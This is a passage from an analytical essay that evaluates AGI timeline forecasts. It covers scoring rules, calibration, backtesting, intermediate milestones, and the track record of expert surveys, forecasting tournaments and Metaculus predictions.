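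A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. That takes many questions to establish, and it doesn't make her useful. Anyone can be well calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin. We can split an average Brier score to show what is missing:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

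Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is largest when they happen half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events with different chances of happening, and is zero in the coin example.

We also need to compare her with a simple baseline, such as always giving the base rate or always predicting no change. Someone who had given AGI a 2% chance in every year since 1956 would have an average Brier score of 0.0004 so far. That looks excellent, but someone who had given it a 0% chance every year would have a perfect score of zero.

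### Does skill last over decades?

Some people are good at forecasting events a few months ahead, but it is much less clear that they could do the same decades ahead. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, covered one to six months. Muehlhauser looked for evidence about longer-range forecasts and found he could learn little from it. Usually there was no baseline to compare the forecasts with, and often the organisers seemed to have no plan to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

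The best evidence so far came later. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters had estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. These are the average Brier scores:

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
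|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters mostly beat the base rates, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated those rates from what happened afterwards. Nuclear specialists still outperformed non-specialists on forecasts 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, so the specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling risky countries from safe ones. Specialist knowledge made no clear difference to forecasts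 about borders at any time range.

The study's results are encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but only mildly so for AGI. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the organisers chose slow-changing subjects to give them a fair chance. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so the specialists knew the steps involved.

Forecasts of nuclear war are a closer match. In 1997 the specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-specialists. That would have reversed the ranking, as the arrival of AGI could for the forecasters who give it 8% and 18%. Tetlock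 and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores for forecasts of catastrophes, to discourage forecasters from dismissing such events.

### Backtests and doubtful inputs

Before the event, a forecaster can backtest her method by giving it only the data available at some earlier date and comparing its output with what followed. Hanson did this by fitting his growth modes to data up to 1900. But he already knew what had happened in the twentieth century, and someone who knows the answer can easily choose a method that happens to produce it.

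A forecast published before the results are known can't have been adjusted to fit them. In late 2025 Redwood Research extended METR's trend and forecast a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. The 50% horizon reached 16 hours about seven months early. The 80% horizon was 70 minutes in February 2026, which is roughly on schedule. These results test a forecast of time horizons, not one of AGI.

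Sensitivity to doubtful inputs is easier to check. The forecaster moves each uncertain input across its plausible range and reports how far the date moves. According to METR, one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move its date by about two decades. A forecaster who finds both ends of that parameter's range plausible should give a distribution wide enough to include both dates. The check should also cover the choice of method. Gott's rule seems to have no doubtful inputs, yet its answer changes greatly when we count researchers instead of years.

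### Predictions along the way

Two forecasters can give the same probability but disagree about the assumptions behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having the bomb by 2007. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. If both became sure that the regime would survive, the first would move to 90% and the second to 20%.

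The most useful intermediate predictions are therefore those to which rival forecasters give very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster with short timelines gives a 2027 milestone a 60% chance and one with long timelines gives it 10%. If the milestone doesn't happen, the odds shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. In the opening example, the arrival of AGI itself would shift the odds by the same factor.

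Redwood Research tried to find predictions that could be checked before the date of Anthropic's forecast, which was "powerful AI" by early 2027. It took the term to mean AI that can automate practically all AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have been wrong. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, and its wording varied from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%. With those numbers, a miss would shift the odds towards Redwood by a factor of 1.9, and a success would shift them towards Anthropic by a factor of 8.3.

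July 2027 is a late date to find out that powerful AI has already arrived. Redwood therefore took the schedule of the *AI 2027* story, compressed it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | (starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most that take two weeks |
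| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Practically all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Anthropic never endorsed these steps, and a sudden breakthrough could make its forecast come true without them. The steps are also hard for outsiders to check. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift is 2, which is too low for the June step, but the survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4, which is high enough. Redwood also suggested halving METR's time horizon to estimate the length of tasks that AI can do inside the company. The June step would then require a METR horizon of about 160 hours, ten times the longest that METR can measure reliably.

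A measure that is easy to count can be uninformative. One example is the share of code written by AI, which Amodei predicted would reach 90%. Redwood points out that when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's committed code, employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Rival forecasters also need to agree in advance on what would change their minds, since discussion may not be enough. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and successful general forecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

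Even a good record on intermediate predictions may not tell us much about the final date. The experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated how to validate forecasts as both the most important and the most feasible research question in the field. But the study did not settle whether near-term progress can validate a longer-term forecast.

### Revisions should average zero

We can also judge a forecaster by how she changes her mind. Suppose she gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance, and a new system is about to take a test. She thinks it has a 40% chance of passing, and a pass would raise her probability to 45%. A failure must then lower it to 20%, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If she would stay at 30% after a failure, she expects to end up at 36% on average, so her forecast should already be 36%.

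A rational forecaster's expected revision is therefore zero, even though she will revise her forecast often. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, the chance of five in a row in the same direction is only 1 in 16. A long run suggests that she is responding too slowly to evidence or started with a poor forecast.

However, the rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance every year always has a median about thirteen and a half years away. Each year without AGI moves that date a year later, even though she has made no mistake. Her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, such as 2036, also falls a little in each such year, but this is balanced by the small chance each year that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. A run of small moves towards later dates is therefore weak evidence of error.

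Repeated shifts towards earlier dates are more suspicious, because the passing of time without AGI can't explain them. Forecasts have generally moved earlier since 2020, which may be a sign that forecasters updated slowly. But many of them were reacting to the same progress in language models, so we shouldn't count each as a separate case. Passing the test also doesn't show that a forecast is good, because someone who ignores all evidence and never revises their forecast will pass too.

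### What each method can meet

We can score any forecast that gives a probability, so the table covers the other criteria.

| Criterion | Base rates | Anthropic arguments | Trends | Causal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise milestone | Hard, because past cases differ | No, the rule doesn't specify how a process ends | Yes for the time horizon, no for AGI | Yes, but outsiders may be unable to check it |
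| Calibration and skill | Possible on other technologies | Possible on other processes, such as theatre runs | Yes, a year or two ahead | Only for near-term outputs |
| Backtest | Possible, but Davidson hadn't done one | Yes, on other processes | Yes | Partly, as AI did little research before 2025 |
| Stable under doubtful inputs | No, 1% to 18% in Davidson's case | No, the unit changes everything | No, the start date matters | Often no, by years or decades |
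| Intermediate predictions | Only that AGI hasn't arrived yet | Only that the process hasn't ended yet | Every new measurement | Many, including effects of a change in compute |
| Expected revision of zero | Follows from the formula | Follows from the formula | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster |

Trend extrapolation does best on the checks we can carry out now. But those checks test predictions of next year's time horizon, and a forecaster still has to judge what horizon amounts to AGI. Causal models make more testable predictions, which is an advantage even when some turn out wrong. Base rates and anthropic arguments are hard to refute mainly because they predict so little before the event. Gruetzemacher's experts also preferred trend extrapolation. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated it 4.1 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, compared with 3.3 and 3.0 for reasoning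 like the doomsday argument, though only six people rated each.

### Broad timelines

If we can't tell which forecasters are right, we could plan for all their forecasts. Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He says a narrow range requires believing that equally well-informed people who disagree with you hardly ever see things more clearly than you do. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

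Ord points out that forecasters known for short timelines often have broad distributions too. One of Kokotajlo's distributions, for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. It gives 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

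Ord concludes that governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but that people working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner than that, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

One commenter accepts the broad distribution but not the plan. He thinks most people should still focus on an early arrival, because fewer people are preparing for it, it is more dangerous, and work aimed at it will mostly still be useful if AI comes late. Ord agrees that neglected work is worth more and that this can outweigh the chance of being too late. So people with the same distribution can reasonably make different plans.

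Another commenter objects that Ord's milestone is too vague. Ord has in mind something like the point where AI could take over from humanity or has doubled the rate of technological progress, and people might argue for years about whether that had happened. Ord replies that a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, makes the date depend on irrelevant details, like which jobs the law reserves for humans. This is a fair defence of using the milestone for planning, but nobody may ever be able to score his forecast.

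### Are the numbers worth stating?

Some people think probabilities of AGI are too subjective to be worth stating. One critic puts the chance of AGI within ten years well below 0.05%, but says that such guesses, including this one, have very little value and may be worse than no guess at all. The critic gives a number only because others in the debate expect one, and would rather discuss how AI systems work. The critic also shares Deutsch's doubts about predicting discoveries, and says better test scores might never turn into real ability, just as no level of skill at Go would show that a program could bake a croissant.

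An opponent replied that someone who thinks AGI can't be forecast shouldn't also be very confident that it is far away. People have to make decisions in the meantime. Ord compares a government that picks its favourite date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is also a decision, and probably a bad one if it clears only when AGI is about to arrive.

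A rough probability is often accurate enough to make a decision. Suppose that each $1 spent preparing for AGI by 2036 would save $50 if it arrives by then. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so estimates of 8% and 18% both justify it, while an estimate of 0.05% does not.

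## How have earlier timeline forecasts fared?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed was too early. This record is weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems, because until human-level AI arrives, we can learn that a predicted date was too early but not that it was too late. A prediction of 2150 made in 1960, for example, can't have failed yet. Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test because they can miss in either direction.

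### The early optimists

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many old predictions to their original sources and dated the peak of optimism about AI to 1956–1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved sixteen years later in eight years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

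Some of the most famous predictions are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald", which suggests it was not carefully checked.

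A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of opinion at the time. 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Both deadlines have passed, so more than half of the respondents were too early, but the largest group's answer hasn't been proved wrong. The respondents apparently weren't asked how confident they were, so we can't score their answers as probabilities.

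After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. Sceptics who cite seventy years of false alarms are therefore partly counting excitement about narrower systems.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction gave a range. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting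 when human-level AI would arrive. They also tested the popular idea that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, and found that only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and three others were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by group:

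| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People working on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, perhaps because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work.

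Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". That preference can be rational, since a steady 3.4% chance every year always puts the median about twenty years away. But if that had been the true chance since 1956, the probability of seventy years without AGI would have been only about 9%, so forecasters who kept saying "twenty years" were probably too optimistic for much of that time.

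The collection is narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 of its forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. (He counts 5, 18 and 23 forecasts from these sources and 29 others, which adds up to 75. The 29 should probably be 19, which gives a total of 65 and matches the 70%.) Collectors with different contacts might have found quite different predictions.

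### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this bias by putting the same question to everyone who has published at certain conferences. The research group AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016. The figures for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, have moved steadily earlier:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
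|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the first two dates come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The 2042 figure therefore doesn't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

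The largest shift, of twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, so researchers seem to have been surprised. Some of the change could also come from who answered, since each round had different respondents. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people optimistic about the field, while Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These biases could push the median in opposite directions.

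*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later. It has since moved to 2098. The gap between the forecasts from the two questions has shrunk from about a century to 56 years, and the researchers who ran the survey still can't fully explain it.

None of these dates has arrived, so the researchers' forecasts can be tested only on the smaller milestones in the surveys. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. He thought the results were slight evidence that the researchers had been right about which areas would advance fastest.

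### The 2022 tournament

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters who took part in the four-month tournament on threats to humanity had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025. Superforecasters have an excellent record on short-range questions about world events.

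Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the two groups did about equally well on them. Besides AI, the questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, so equal performance overall doesn't mean equal performance on AI.

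Superforecasters gave the AI progress outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki (2026). Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. About one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen, so the gold medal alone wouldn't show much. The low average across several questions is more worrying. However, these questions all concern the same few years of rapid progress in language models, so anyone who expected faster progress in 2022, for good reasons or bad, would have done better on most of them.

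### An expert panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported median AGI dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

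Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly these two views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. Experts also have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, because the panel's question is about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

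That kind of question is easy to misreport. The institute's launch report on the panel originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, described in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could expect that share of votes and still be almost certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen.

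Experts on the panel disagree widely even about narrower achievements. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI about an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because experts who underestimate test scores can still be right that those scores matter little for AGI.

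### What people predicted for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the results. The starting scores below include o3, a system OpenAI announced that December.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
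| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

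Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was only 57% of the actual gain. Some participants hadn't looked at the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The miss on OSWorld grew when Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Errors in the tests complicate these comparisons. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited, at least 59.4% had tests that would reject some correct solutions. A system that failed only those problems, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, would score about 84%. The forecast of 88% may have been too high partly because the tests were faulty. Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after errors turned up in 42% of its problems, which makes the close match at 40% less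 impressive.

Revenue was much harder to predict. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, and the real one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8 times in a year, while the growth rates that many participants used went no higher than tripling. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

The participants also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its systems for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to support a conclusion.

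### Forecasts that were too fast

Many of the most prominent predictions about 2025 failed in the other direction. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), from an anonymous website, had settled five well-known AI predictions by September 2026, four of them about 2025, and marked only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal as correct. One of the four failures was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. We shouldn't treat one in five as a base rate for AI forecasts, because the site deliberately collects the predictions that got the most attention.

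It also marks Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 as missed. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, eight months after that deadline, was over 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's prediction was therefore much closer to the May 2026 figure than a prediction of no change would have been.

The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* story and estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The story was published in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, but in the story, progress accelerates as AI takes over research, and 2025 was too early to test that part.

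The forecasters have since moved their dates later and then, in 2026, earlier again. The grade for 2025 therefore shows that the story was too fast, but it does not show that their current forecasts are too fast.

### Metaculus changes direction

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a set of tests including a Turing test and an old Atari game. The second has stricter tests. The median forecasts for both moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023, as language models improved faster than most people had expected. In 2025 and 2026 the median for weakly general AI moved later. In late July 2026 it was August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the stricter question was October 2032.

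The later shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic, because the median moves later as time passes without the milestone being reached. The wording of the weakly general AI question may also matter, because a system has to pass all the tests. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to run an old-fashioned Turing test or train an AI on an Atari game.

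### Which methods did better?

Few forecasts used a single method, so we can only sort the results roughly.

| Method | What we can check so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Whether AGI arrived in each past year | Right, but so was everyone who gave a low probability |
| Trends | METR's time horizon and some benchmark scores | Often close, otherwise mostly too slow |
| Causal models | Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress | Too slow |
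| Models combined with judgement | The pace of 2025 in *AI 2027* | Too fast |
| Expert judgement | The 1972 survey and the 2022 tournament | Often too early on human-level AI, too slow on benchmarks |

Extrapolating trends has the best record on questions about the next year or two. Redwood Research's extrapolation of METR's time horizon was too slow for one measure and about right for the other, and participants in the 2025 survey made their worst benchmark error partly by neglecting a trend. The Wharton team's S-curve, which departed from the trend, soon proved too low. But extrapolation has done badly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The only three individual forecasts the collectors found from 1971 to 1992 were all made by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain, and one of Moravec's gave a date of 2010.

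Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that models beat expert judgement, but their evidence is five case studies. The misread spreadsheet accidentally provides another comparison. Grace points out that it shows predictions based on expert authority giving much the same dates as the rest. She gives this little weight because the same people often gave reasons on one occasion and not on another. Kurzweil, for example, gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned computer hardware.

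Larger sets of questions exist, but they test only short-range forecasts. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invites people to repeat the 2025 exercise, with new questions about how much AI speeds up work. Several more years of such surveys could show who is good at predicting benchmarks and revenue.

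Accurate benchmark forecasts may not show whose AGI date to believe. Half of the participants in the 2025 survey expected HLMI by 2030. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at about the same time, in December 2024, gave 2042 for the same definition. The first group predicted benchmarks well, but within it, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did as well as those who expected it sooner, or slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI's suggested explanation is that some people expect long timelines because they think AI can reach high benchmark scores and still be far from HLMI.
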